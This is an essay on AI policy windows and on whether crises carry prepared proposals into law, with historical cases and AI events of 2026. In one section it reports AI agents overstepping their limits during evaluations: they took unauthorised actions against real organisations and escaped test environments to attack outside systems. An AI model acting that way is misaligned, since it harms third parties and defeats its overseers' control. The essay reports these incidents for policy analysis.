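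*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post from mid-2026, lists the conditions an event must meet to serve as a warning shot. It has to happen early, suddenly and visibly enough to surprise people. They also have to blame AI for it and want to restrain AI development as a result. An AI-made pandemic does badly on the last two conditions, because its origin would be hard to trace and governments would want more AI to develop vaccines. An attack on vital infrastructure is easier to trace, but companies would say that defenders need better AI. The post concludes that nobody should wait for a warning shot.

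That conclusion follows, but it is an argument against waiting for a crisis, and advocates can prepare without waiting. They can also address several of the weak points. The last item on the post's checklist is a well-developed policy response with well-placed supporters, which a prepared package provides. Leicht wants policy organisations to invest in tracing harms to AI while politicians are still paying attention. In the Hugging Face case nobody had to trace anything because, according to LawAI, OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the EU's AI Office. Another company might not disclose an incident, so a law requiring disclosure is one of the most useful preparations for a crisis, and advocates have to get it passed beforehand.

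### It may be the wrong crisis for the draft

The first AI crisis to grip the public might have little to do with frontier safety. Leicht suggests it could be a faked video that sets off a stock-market panic, or a wave of job losses, after which politicians would call in unions and employers rather than experts on loss of control. He thinks the first shock will matter most, because afterwards the parties will have taken positions and passed laws. As a warning, he cites the French leaders who recognised the German threat in the 1930s and responded with the Maginot Line, fortifications designed for the previous war.

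The events of 2026 suggest that he overstates this. ChatGPT had already forced politicians to form a view of AI in 2023, but Mythos still changed some minds three years later, including David Sacks's on cyberattacks.

Dividing a proposal into separable modules partly solves this problem, since a group can offer whichever section suits the event. Leicht also recommends alliances with unions and AI ethicists, because an unexpected crisis could suddenly make them influential. Elmore would teach the public a general outlook instead of particular scenarios, because nobody can predict how an AI system will go wrong. Her position, that developers should pause whatever looks dangerous until somebody has investigated it, fits almost any incident but is harder to turn into a statute. A legislator worried about faked videos, for example, has no obvious reason to stop a training run.

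Advocates may be tempted to stretch an incident to fit a proposal they have already drafted. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* advises them to publicise the incidents that would best justify their preferred policies even to a non-technical sceptic who cares mainly about national security. This is sound advice when the incident supports the policy, but otherwise officials will eventually notice the mismatch and advocates will lose credibility, as Leicht thinks they did over biological weapons in 2024. *Preparing for a warning shot* mentions the related danger that researchers who believe the risks are very high have a motive to exaggerate ambiguous evidence.

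### Opponents prepare too

Companies will have their own drafts and explanations ready. By gabsherm's count, they already have more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending. Some crises would help companies more than their critics. After a cyberattack or a pandemic, a company could offer its models as the solution and ask for fewer restrictions on them.

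Safety advocates can therefore expect to gain less from a crisis, but an unprepared group would do even worse. Holding proposals back for a crisis may also be undemocratic. In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), the journalist Naomi Klein accused Friedman's followers of using crises to push through policies that the public would otherwise have resisted. Safety advocates with a secret draft and a friendly senator would face the same accusation. They can reduce the problem by publishing the draft early, which gives opponents time to attack it but also exposes its mistakes before it becomes law.

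### Is it wrong to plan around a disaster?

Elmore finds it callous to hope for a disaster that would make advocacy easier, and thinks such hopes distract people from preventing one. She also considers them lazy, since a disaster will persuade only people who have already been taught to understand it. One commenter proposed hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", which need not involve deaths.

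The same commenter thought that advocates who expect such windows should hold some proposals in reserve, build relationships before asking for anything, and avoid statements that would reduce their influence today, even if those statements would sound reasonable in a crisis. Elmore agreed, as long as others kept up the slow work of persuasion. The two approaches are still in some tension, because a campaigner who speaks bluntly about extinction every week prepares the public to interpret a disaster but may also weaken the credibility that an insider is trying to preserve.

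People can prepare proposals for a crisis without hoping for one. Taken to its limit, hoping for a warning shot would make it a mistake to prevent small accidents, because each could have taught something. Incident reporting, emergency contacts and a tested way to shut a system down would also limit the damage if the crisis came.

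## Can a window be recognised in time?

Advocates who push now, hold back or prepare for a crisis all assume that they can tell an open window from a closed one. If they push when it is closed, they lose credibility and goodwill they need for later requests. If they hold back a draft, they may miss the weeks when somebody would have used it. The evidence suggests that people can often predict when a scheduled window will open, and can tell fairly well when one is closed. They are much worse at judging whether an open window will lead to a law.

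### How predictable windows were in Canada

In 1998 Howlett complained that scholars had used Kingdon's model all over the world without testing it. He counted how often members of Canada's federal parliament mentioned six issues between 1977 and 1992: Native affairs, the constitution, drug abuse, acid rain, the nuclear industry and capital punishment. That gave him 183 monthly figures for each issue. He compared them with press coverage, crime and unemployment rates, and the dates of elections, budgets, throne speeches (in which a government sets out its plans for a session) and meetings of the federal and provincial heads of government.

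His results for the four kinds of window were as follows:

- Routine windows, which follow the institutional calendar, appeared for every issue. All six came up more often around throne speeches, five around budgets and four around the heads of government's meetings. Mentions of the six together also rose before and after elections.
- Spillover windows, in which one issue draws in another, appeared for two of the three pairs he tested. Attention to Native affairs and to the constitution rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.52. The link between acid rain and nuclear power was much weaker, at 0.10.
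- Discretionary windows, in which politicians choose to take up a public concern, were rare. Press coverage clearly led parliamentary attention only for capital punishment, by two months, and there was some sign that crime rates led mentions of drugs.
- Random windows, which follow a crisis or accident, did not appear at all. Attention to each issue rose and fell in fairly regular cycles.

Howlett concluded that the most institutionalised windows are also the most common. He did not count individual windows, so the study gives no figure for the share that were predictable. The correlations with the calendar were weak. The strongest, between the constitution and meetings of the heads of government, was 0.27, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the monthly variation.

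The finding on random windows is the least convincing. Howlett tested for a series that is irregular throughout, so he could easily have missed one or two shocks in a series that otherwise follows the parliamentary year. His nuclear figures cover the years of the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents, and it is hard to believe that Canadian politicians ignored both.

He also measured attention rather than laws, and noted that many issues reach the agenda and then disappear before a government acts. An advocate can use the calendar to predict when legislators will be willing to discuss a subject, but can't use the Canadian data to predict what they will pass.

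### Why scholars tend to find windows afterwards

Michael Jones and colleagues carried out the largest check on how researchers use Kingdon's multiple streams model in their 2016 review, *A River Runs Through It*. Of 1,933 works published since 2000 that cited Kingdon, they found 311 that applied the model. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) reports that 132 of these dealt with the United States and 205 with Europe, some with both. Most of the literature inspired by the model used Kingdon's ideas only superficially.

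In *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, Cairney and Jones (2016) closely read 41 articles, most of them chosen by a leading supporter of the model as good examples. Few engaged seriously with wider policy theory, and some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's own concepts. Cairney and Jones blame a low "barrier to entry", meaning that a researcher can read one book, or a couple of chapters, and write a publishable case study without testing any hypothesis.

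A case study of this sort usually starts from a law and works backwards. The researcher will nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a helpful politician, because every law has them. Herweg and colleagues quote the complaint that the model then becomes a "deus ex machina in ex-post argumentation", meaning that it can explain any result after the fact. This is a much bigger problem for advocates than for scholars, because advocates can't use a window they recognise only once a law has passed.

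Critics also doubt that the three streams are independent. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know a solution exists. Khanal and colleagues found the same technology companies active in every stream. If the streams influence one another, an advocate who sees all three line up has weaker evidence of a window than it seems, because the three signs may have a single cause.

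Researchers could correct for hindsight by studying windows that opened without leading to policy change, but Herweg and colleagues found only a few such studies. One of them, Zahariadis's study of the 1993 privatisation of British Rail, examines six windows between 1974 and 1992. Someone who forecast privatisation each time a window opened would have been wrong most of the time.

### What the testable versions add

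Since 2015, a group of mostly European scholars has turned Kingdon's metaphors into hypotheses about when policy change becomes more likely. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, think this work has answered much of the old criticism, and that scholars who still just tell stories can no longer say they lack better tools.

The definitions help advocates mainly because they no longer depend on the outcome. On 4 November 2026, an observer could have said that a window had opened in the politics stream in Washington, because Congress had changed hands, without waiting to see whether it passed anything. The separate decision stage, in which someone has to find a majority for a particular text, also explains how a window can stay open for months without producing a law.

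But the model does not quantify "more likely". Most applications are still case studies, although a few researchers have tested parts of the model statistically. Hemesath has derived further hypotheses about how the process changes with the kind of uncertainty policymakers face. Herweg and colleagues admit that most studies do not explain how coupling, the most important step, happens. Some of the evidence they recommend also arrives too late for an advocate to use. They suggest using memoirs and interviews with the people involved to learn how politicians perceived the national mood. An advocate at the time has to rely on polls and whatever politicians tell the press.

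### The signs practitioners read

In the problem stream, practitioners mostly look at polls. Polls on whether people agree with a proposal are a poor guide, since respondents can agree without giving anything up. Polls in which people name the most important problem are better, and in 2026 AI looked far less important to voters in those polls than in the first kind.

Leicht thinks that polls asking people to name the most important problem can also mislead. Once AI affects people's lives, they may report it as a worry about jobs, inequality or the power of technology billionaires, so the share who name AI itself stays low. This is plausible, but it makes the claim that people care about AI very hard to disprove, because almost any economic complaint could count as evidence for it.

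A dramatic incident is another uncertain sign of a window. Kingdon thought even a major event may not hold officials' attention unless it reinforces a worry they already had. Mythos met that condition, because officials were already worried about cyberattacks.

The state of the economy also matters, though it is unclear in which direction. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes a study of 181 AI bills in American states from 2018 to 2022. States were less likely to adopt AI policies when inflation or unemployment rose, which Parinandi attributes to lawmakers' fear of being blamed for making things worse. The data end at about the time ChatGPT came out. In August 2026 Leicht told ChinaTalk that even a small rise in unemployment could become a major political issue if people blamed it on AI. If so, rising unemployment could now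 lead to a rush of AI laws, rather than discouraging them as it did before.

In the policy stream, a text that rival camps have agreed on is a much stronger sign of a window than the number of bills. Cairney and Zahariadis note that when a major law looks likely, all sorts of participants hurry to attach their favourite solutions to it. The many AI bills that Democrats had ready in late 2026 therefore show that they expected to legislate, but not that they agreed on what to pass.

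The politics stream offers the most concrete signs, and each of them misled somebody in 2025 or 2026:

- Sponsors in both parties may speak only for themselves. The Great American AI Act had one from each party, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. The backing of a committee chair or a party leader is worth more.
- Committee time shows that a chair is interested, but party leaders control the floor. The AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 got no further before the autumn.
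- A must-pass bill is almost certain to become law, but an addition to it isn't. Supporters of preemption tried two such bills in 2025 and failed both times. Leicht thinks that a single influential legislator can sink a contentious addition, and that every last-minute attempt uses up goodwill.

These signs are better for ruling out a window than for confirming one. A bill with no agreed text, no influential sponsor and no route to a vote will almost certainly fail, but one with all three may still fail. Some windows also begin with events that nobody in AI policy is following. Brookings's examples are a newly appointed judge and an argument between political parties.

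### Leicht's forecast for 2026 and 2027

Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (January 2026) is unusually easy to check because it gives dates and reasons for its predictions. Leicht expected deadlock in Congress until the November midterms. He predicted that a brief window would open when the new Congress met in January 2027, because few members would still be content to have done nothing about AI, and would close around late 2027, once candidates began preparing for the presidential primaries.

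| Prediction | Events to 5 December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Congress will be deadlocked until the midterms | Congress passed neither preemption nor a frontier safety law before the election | Right |
| Supporters of preemption will probably try to pair it with child safety | The White House framework of March combined the two | Right |
| Little else will happen in AI policy before the midterms | In June the administration temporarily cut off access to Mythos and held up an OpenAI model | Wrong |
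| AI will not decide the midterms, and the results will be too noisy to interpret | Over half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced them, but evidence on which candidates gained is mixed | Partly right |
| A window for substantial legislation may open early in the new Congress | Members have many bills ready, but the new Congress has not met | Too early |
| The president will probably sign what Congress passes | Trump threatened vetoes before the election and has since opposed "any form of robust regulation" | Too early, but doubtful |
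| The window will close as the primaries approach | The campaign has not begun | Too early |

Leicht also discussed the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored New York's safety law for frontier developers and faced opposition from Leading the Future, the industry-funded political network. Leicht thought Bores would probably lose because the field was crowded. He raised the race mainly to warn that the network could claim a defeat as its own victory, whatever the cause. One primary cannot confirm or refute a forecast of "likely" with no probability attached, and its result would be very weak evidence about Congress either way.

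The deadlock was the easiest of these predictions to get right. Anyone who had predicted each year since 2023 that no comprehensive federal AI law would pass would have been right every time. Leicht deserves more credit for his reasoning, which was that Democrats could get any law on offer in 2026 from the next Congress too, on better terms and with more of the political credit. House Democrats acted as if they believed this when they rejected the June compromise.

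He was less accurate about events and public opinion. He did not foresee Mythos, the July escape of OpenAI's agents or the company heads' calls for a slowdown, and as late as August he told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't be surprised if the midterms were "fairly quiet" on AI. There was far more alarm than he had expected, but Congress still kept to the timetable he had described. This fits Howlett's finding that the institutional calendar is easier to predict than anything else, though one analyst's forecast is weak evidence.

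Leicht argues that the window will close in late 2027 because politicians who want to campaign on an issue prefer to leave it unsettled, the same incentive that blocked the June draft. He expects Republican rivals to attack Vance over the administration's record on AI, and Democratic moderates and populists to fight each other over AI. But he also assumed majorities thin enough for a few ambitious defectors to sink a bill. Democrats will have a large majority in the House, so defectors will matter less there, though they could still be decisive in the Senate because of the filibuster.

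If the forecast is right, the window will last nine to eleven months. A sponsor who starts drafting in spring 2027 would probably run out of time, based on Green-Lowe's estimate of how long Congress takes to pass a bill.

### The claims of September 2026

In the autumn of 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether a window was open in Congress. OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought Congress could still pass safety rules before adjourning. A week later, Everett and Gold reported that the time before the midterms had almost run out, and Senator Kennedy doubted that the weeks after the election would be any better.

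Everett and Gold were right about the period before the election. Lehane's deadline has not quite passed, since the outgoing Congress is still sitting in early December and has a defence bill to finish. However, no frontier safety rules are close to becoming law. Kennedy's doubts about the weeks after the election seem justified so far.

Lehane emphasised the recent jump in AI capabilities, which had put the subject on the agenda, whereas Everett and Gold asked what the Senate could still vote on. In the terms of the later model, an agenda window was open but the decision window was closed.

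They also had different reasons for speaking. Lehane was calling for action, and anyone who wants a law has an incentive to describe the window as open, because legislators are more likely to spend time on a bill they think can pass. Kennedy's pessimism about broader bills is more credible in one respect, because he wanted Congress to act on AI, but it also helped him present his narrow bill as the only practical option. He told Everett and Gold that he didn't know whether any senator would object to the bill, and the Senate blocked it the same day.

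## Do crises carry prepared proposals into law?

In a severe crisis, everyone in government would know that a policy window was open, so advocates would hardly need to judge that for themselves. Those who prepare for a crisis are instead counting on politicians under pressure to use a text that somebody has already written. History only partly supports this expectation. Several famous crisis laws did grow out of older proposals, but advocates tend to overstate how finished those proposals were and to leave out the disasters after which a finished bill still failed.

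### What makes a disaster change policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), the American political scientist Thomas Birkland used newspaper coverage and testimony at hearings to compare what happened in Congress after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls a disaster a "potential" focusing event because it may not change anyone's mind.

Disasters advanced policy most when an organised group already had a proposal to offer. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers went to Congress to ask for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes were at least as destructive, but no comparable group of specialists was pressing for a hurricane policy, and the hearings dealt mainly with relief for the places hit. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, there were organised groups on both sides. Opponents of nuclear power thought the accident proved how dangerous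 reactors were, while the industry took it as proof that the safety systems worked, since very little radiation had escaped. Regulators tightened their rules, but Congress did comparatively little.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 is the clearest case of a crisis carrying a prepared proposal into law. Congress had tried for about 14 years to agree on a national law on liability for oil spills, but failed mainly because the House wanted it to override stricter state rules and the Senate refused. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Seventeen months later the Act became law, with no votes against the final text. It let states set stricter rules and required new tankers to have double hulls. Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply in the following years, though they fell elsewhere too.

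Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) examines whether governments learn from such events, which is a stricter test than whether they pass a law. Specialists know about the earthquake danger outside California, for example, but the public there is much less aware of it. Such a gap can evidently last for decades if the disasters keep happening somewhere else.

In a 2009 article based on 15 cases, Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell describe two linked contests that follow a crisis. Officeholders and their critics fight over who is to blame, while supporters of existing policy defend it against people who want to change it. One side may call the event an unfortunate accident that requires no change, and the other may call it proof that the whole policy has failed. A group with a draft bill is therefore only one of the contestants that want to use the crisis.

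In an earlier article, Boin and 't Hart argued that it is awkward for leaders to use an emergency for reform, because they have to reassure people that existing institutions can cope and then announce soon afterwards that the same institutions need an overhaul. Boin and 't Hart (2022) returned to the subject after Covid-19 in *From Crisis to Reform?*. They warn that the research gives believers in crisis-led reform little reason for optimism, since so many crises produce no reform. They think the result depends partly on whose account of the crisis people come to accept.

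### The American laws that advocates cite

gabsherm cites three laws as evidence that advocates should prepare proposals in advance. The best example is the USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Clinton administration had asked for several of its surveillance powers after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, and Congress had struck them from the antiterrorism law it passed the next year. The Justice Department sent Congress a new draft about a week after the 2001 attacks, and the Senate passed the final bill by 98 votes to 1.

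The act made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information, which few people now regret. But the government also used one section of it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014 a federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which that programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and Congress ended it in 2015. Prepared proposals, including bad ones, can pass quickly because nobody has time to examine them.

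The bank rescue of 2008 is a weaker example than gabsherm suggests. The Treasury wrote its three-page bill in September, in the days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, not months before the crisis as the essay claims. Treasury officials did already have an emergency plan, a memo of about ten pages from April 2008 that they called "Break the Glass". Congress expanded the September bill to more than a hundred pages, and the House voted that version down on 29 September. Share prices plunged, and Bush signed a revised version on 3 October.

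Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would put money directly into banks, although it had asked Congress for power to buy their troubled assets. The April memo had listed direct investment as an alternative, so officials benefited more from having thought through their options than from having a text ready. The banks stabilised, and the programme eventually cost taxpayers about $31 billion, far below the $700 billion Congress had authorised.

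An outsider's idea did better in the banking rules that followed. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, published an article proposing a commission to regulate mortgages and credit cards, much as the Consumer Product Safety Commission already regulated household products. President Obama's administration took up the idea, and Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's collapse. Warren was less of an outsider by then, because she chaired the panel that monitored the bank rescue for Congress.

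gabsherm's remaining example is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up in 2018 with four of its own members among the commissioners. It published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020. In December of that year, investigators revealed that hackers had got into US government networks through software made by the company SolarWinds. The essay connects the hack to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which drew on the commission's work, and adds that roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations took effect over five years.

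The hack looks less important given the dates. Congress put about 25 of the recommendations, the largest batch, into its annual defence bill. The Senate gave that bill final approval on 11 December 2020, two days before the SolarWinds hack became public. (President Trump vetoed the bill for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him.) These recommendations passed without the crisis because the commission had members in Congress and could attach its proposals to a bill that had to pass.

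The hack more plausibly helped the reporting law, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours. Even so, the law took another 15 months to pass. In that time, a ransomware attack shut down a major fuel pipeline, and an attempt to attach the proposal to the next defence bill failed. The responsible agency then missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules.

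The 80 per cent figure is also generous. In 2024 the commission's successor body, CSC 2.0, reported that the government had carried out or nearly carried out about that share of the recommendations. A year later, CSC 2.0 reported that progress had gone backwards.

### Agreements between governments

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House also cite history to argue that an AI crisis could lead to international rules. They say the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986 brought governments to agree on safety norms. The Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing about the accident until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a government to warn others about an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for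 help.

Government experts drafted both texts in less than four weeks that summer. They could work so quickly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The agency's director general, Hans Blix, and its existing staff carried the work forward. This is probably the best historical precedent for preparing a treaty before a crisis creates demand for it.

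But the two conventions mainly oblige governments to communicate and cooperate. Governments did not adopt a treaty on nuclear plant safety until 1994, and it relies on them reviewing one another's reports, with no penalties. They adopted a prepared text quickly after Chernobyl partly because it left the harder questions for later.

The banking crisis followed a similar pattern, but more slowly. By the end of 2010, regulators had agreed on Basel III, which makes banks hold more capital against losses. They worked through a committee of banking supervisors that had existed since the 1970s.

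The evidence that WannaCry carried prepared proposals into law is weaker. The ransomware spread to computers in about 150 countries in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with strengthening national cyber authorities and helping to clarify norms for states. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had opened the previous autumn, and the EU had adopted its first cybersecurity directive in July 2016. A UN group negotiating norms for cyberspace broke up without agreement a month after the attack. Because the attackers had used a tool developed by the National Security Agency, US senators introduced a bill on when the government may keep software flaws secret. Congress never passed it, though the White House published its own rules that November.

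Covid-19 was a much larger shock. Governments spent trillions on relief within months but were far slower to pass rules to prevent the next pandemic. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. They left its most disputed part, on sharing pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, to an annex they had yet to negotiate. By then, the United States had announced that it was leaving the organisation.

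In the United States, Congress funded only a small part of the $65 billion pandemic preparedness plan that the Biden administration proposed in 2021, and let parts of the main preparedness law lapse in 2023. An adviser told Nathan and Hyams in 2019 that governments would take pandemics seriously only after a disaster, but Congress's response suggests that even a disaster may not be enough.

### Shocks that produced little law

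Lists of laws passed after crises leave out the crises that led to no law. In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax revealed that hackers had taken personal data on what turned out to be about 147 million Americans. Proposals for a national rule on disclosing data breaches had circulated since 2005. Congress held hearings and members introduced bills, but no such rule passed.

None of the strict bills passed. Companies wanted a national rule to override state laws, and state attorneys general objected. The same dispute had held up the oil spill law until the spill settled it, but the Equifax breach did not settle it this time. Almost every state already had a law on data breaches, so Congress could leave things as they were, and few victims could trace a particular loss to Equifax. The main change Congress made for consumers was free credit freezes, which it included in a 2018 law that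 loosened the post-2008 rules for many banks.

A crisis may not carry a proposal into law even when people have died and the public overwhelmingly supports the proposal. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, senators from both parties wrote a compromise on background checks for gun buyers. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans favoured such checks. The proposal got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of what it needed.

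| Crisis | Prepared beforehand | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Voluntary IAEA guidelines | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Bills stuck over preemption | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| 11 September 2001 | Surveillance powers that Congress had refused | USA PATRIOT Act | 45 days |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Treasury memo of options | Bank rescue | 18 days |
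| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Warren's article | Consumer bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | Existing proposals on background checks | Senate rejection | None passed |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Agencies and an EU directive already in place | Little new law | None major |
| Equifax, 2017 | Bills on data breaches | Free credit freezes | 8 months |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Commission's recommendations | Law on incident reporting | 15 months |
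| Covid-19, 2020 | Existing health regulations | Pandemic agreement, unfinished | 5 years |

Ten well-known cases can't give us a success rate, but they suggest that how quickly a law passes after a crisis depends on what it does. The laws that passed within weeks gave a government money or powers it had asked for to manage an emergency. The three big American laws that put duties on an industry took 15 to 22 months, which gave the industry plenty of time to lobby. Safety rules for AI developers belong in the slower group, so their sponsors would have to keep a bill moving for more than a year after the crisis.

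### The AI incidents of 2026

The most alarming AI incidents of the summer all happened during tests. On 28 July, during a routine evaluation of hacking ability, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations outside the test in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. A person outside the institute stopped the most serious attempt, and investigators found no resulting harm.

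AISI responded by introducing tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and extra checks on test design, and it began auditing earlier evaluations. In October, it published a further analysis of why the models had overstepped their limits (AISI, 2026). None of this gave Britain new powers over developers, and the institute still depended on their consent, as it had since Bletchley. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers.

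In the two other cases, developers' agents left test environments and reached outside systems. One was the Hugging Face incident. In the other, disclosed by Anthropic, Claude attacked three organisations. American politicians reacted quickly. By 23 July, House members had written a kill-switch bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In early September, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senators in both parties made separate demands for information (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*).

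On 30 September Josh Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, which Sam Altman declined to attend. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley wanted developers to pay for any damage their systems cause. A law professor told the senators that existing law might already offer some remedies. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

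Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). But Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). By early December none of these bills had become law.

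Liu reports that a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California the day before the hearing, using the state's existing law on computer access rather than waiting for Congress. It asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and sought no damages. OpenAI called the breach serious but the lawsuit meritless.

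European officials could do more because they already had a law. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. In October it sent both companies formal requests for information, which *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called the first test of those rules. The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January and could fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

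It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because the act exempts research and both companies' agents were being tested when they got out. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed the act's reach. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legislators wrote the exemption before anyone had seen a model in testing attack an outside company. The Commission can demand answers while the dispute continues, whereas American senators could only invite Altman, who refused.

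With the help of AI models, researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. PHP's maintainers issued emergency fixes on 21 October, but word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported five days after the fixes that there had been no mass exploitation. The response was almost entirely technical. Software has always had flaws, and AI had helped the people trying to fix these ones, so the incident gave advocates of AI regulation little support for their proposals.

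### Why none has acted like Chernobyl

The most obvious difference between Chernobyl and the AI incidents is the amount of harm. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months and forced more than 100,000 from their homes. Governments across Europe had to decide whether milk and vegetables were safe to eat. In 2026, most people probably learned of the AI incidents only from the news, and AISI found no real-world harm from its own incidents.

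The incidents can also be read in opposite ways, as Three Mile Island could. An advocate of regulation can say that AI systems attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to. A company can answer that this happened in tests. AISI's account partly supports both. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that protect the public versions, and some tasks were misconfigured. It could not say how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. But it called the behaviour new and sustained, and said several attempts had come close to succeeding.

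AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, which had draft guidelines and a director who could call governments together. The nearest thing to the 1986 convention on early notification is the US–China channel for AI incidents. The July incidents may have made the channel easier to agree on, though the two governments had planned their talks before then. Unlike the channel, the convention specifies what kind of accident a government must report and what information it must give.

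It is too early to conclude that the incidents of 2026 will produce no law. Governments adopted their two conventions within five months of Chernobyl, and about five months have now passed since July. But the American laws on oil spills, banks and cyber incidents are a fairer comparison for rules on AI companies. At their pace, a law prompted by the Hugging Face incident would pass between October 2027 and May 2028. Leicht expects the window in Congress to close just after the earlier of those dates.

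## Does early action last, or does it provoke lasting opposition?

The European Union and the United States both introduced rules for advanced AI models in the policy window that ChatGPT opened. The EU was weeks from being able to enforce its rules when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The American rules were reporting duties, which President Trump cancelled on his first day in office. People who favour an early push can cite the European rules, while those who would hold back can cite the American ones and the opponents who may have organised in response to early bills.

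### Why some reforms outlast the attention behind them

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows major reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing after they became law. According to Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008), these reforms served the general public, had no powerful interest group behind them and often had one against them. Rules on frontier AI also fit this description.

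Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, and airlines then spent heavily on networks that made sense only without it, so few companies wanted the old system back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks, but the committees that grant them kept their powers and lobbyists kept asking for more. Within a few years Congress was adding new ones. Patashnik concludes that a reform lasts when it changes the politics of the subject by destroying the old arrangement of agencies, committees and interests.

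Repealing a law is also harder than stopping a bill. Washington Monthly (2020) explains that laws often pass when the media and activists have focused attention on a problem, and that people who benefit from a law then organise to protect it. Patashnik and Zelizer describe President Johnson's confidence that older Americans would mobilise to defend Medicare, their public health insurance. The programme became a great political success, but it did not lead to the cover for other groups that some of its sponsors had hoped for. An advocate who accepts a weak AI law as a first step can't assume that a second will follow.

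Frontier safety rules have no identifiable beneficiaries to defend them as pensioners defend Medicare, because nobody knows which catastrophe a rule prevented or whom it saved. Their most likely defenders are people who earn a living from them, such as auditors and testing staff, and companies that have already paid to comply. A law can also lead the people it annoys to organise against it, which is the subject of Patashnik's later book, *Countermobilization* (2023).

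### What remained of the measures of 2023 and 2024

| Measure | Legal form | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Presidential order | Ended in January 2025, along with its reporting duties |
| US AI Safety Institute | Office in a department, without a statute | Has a new name and mission; tests models by agreement |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Government body, without a statute | Has a new name; still depends on companies' consent |
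| White House and Seoul commitments | Company promises | Still carry no penalties, but three states require similar safety frameworks by law |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Statute | The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Statute | Most duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months. It failed the legal test, and it also failed Patashnik's, because hardly any company had arranged its business around the reporting duties and none had a reason to defend them.

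The two institutes had no more legal protection than the order, yet they survived changes of government. They had staff and expertise, were of some use to the new ministers, and placed little burden on companies. But their survival matters less than it seems to, because a company can stop cooperating, as Anthropic did in September when it released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the British testers.

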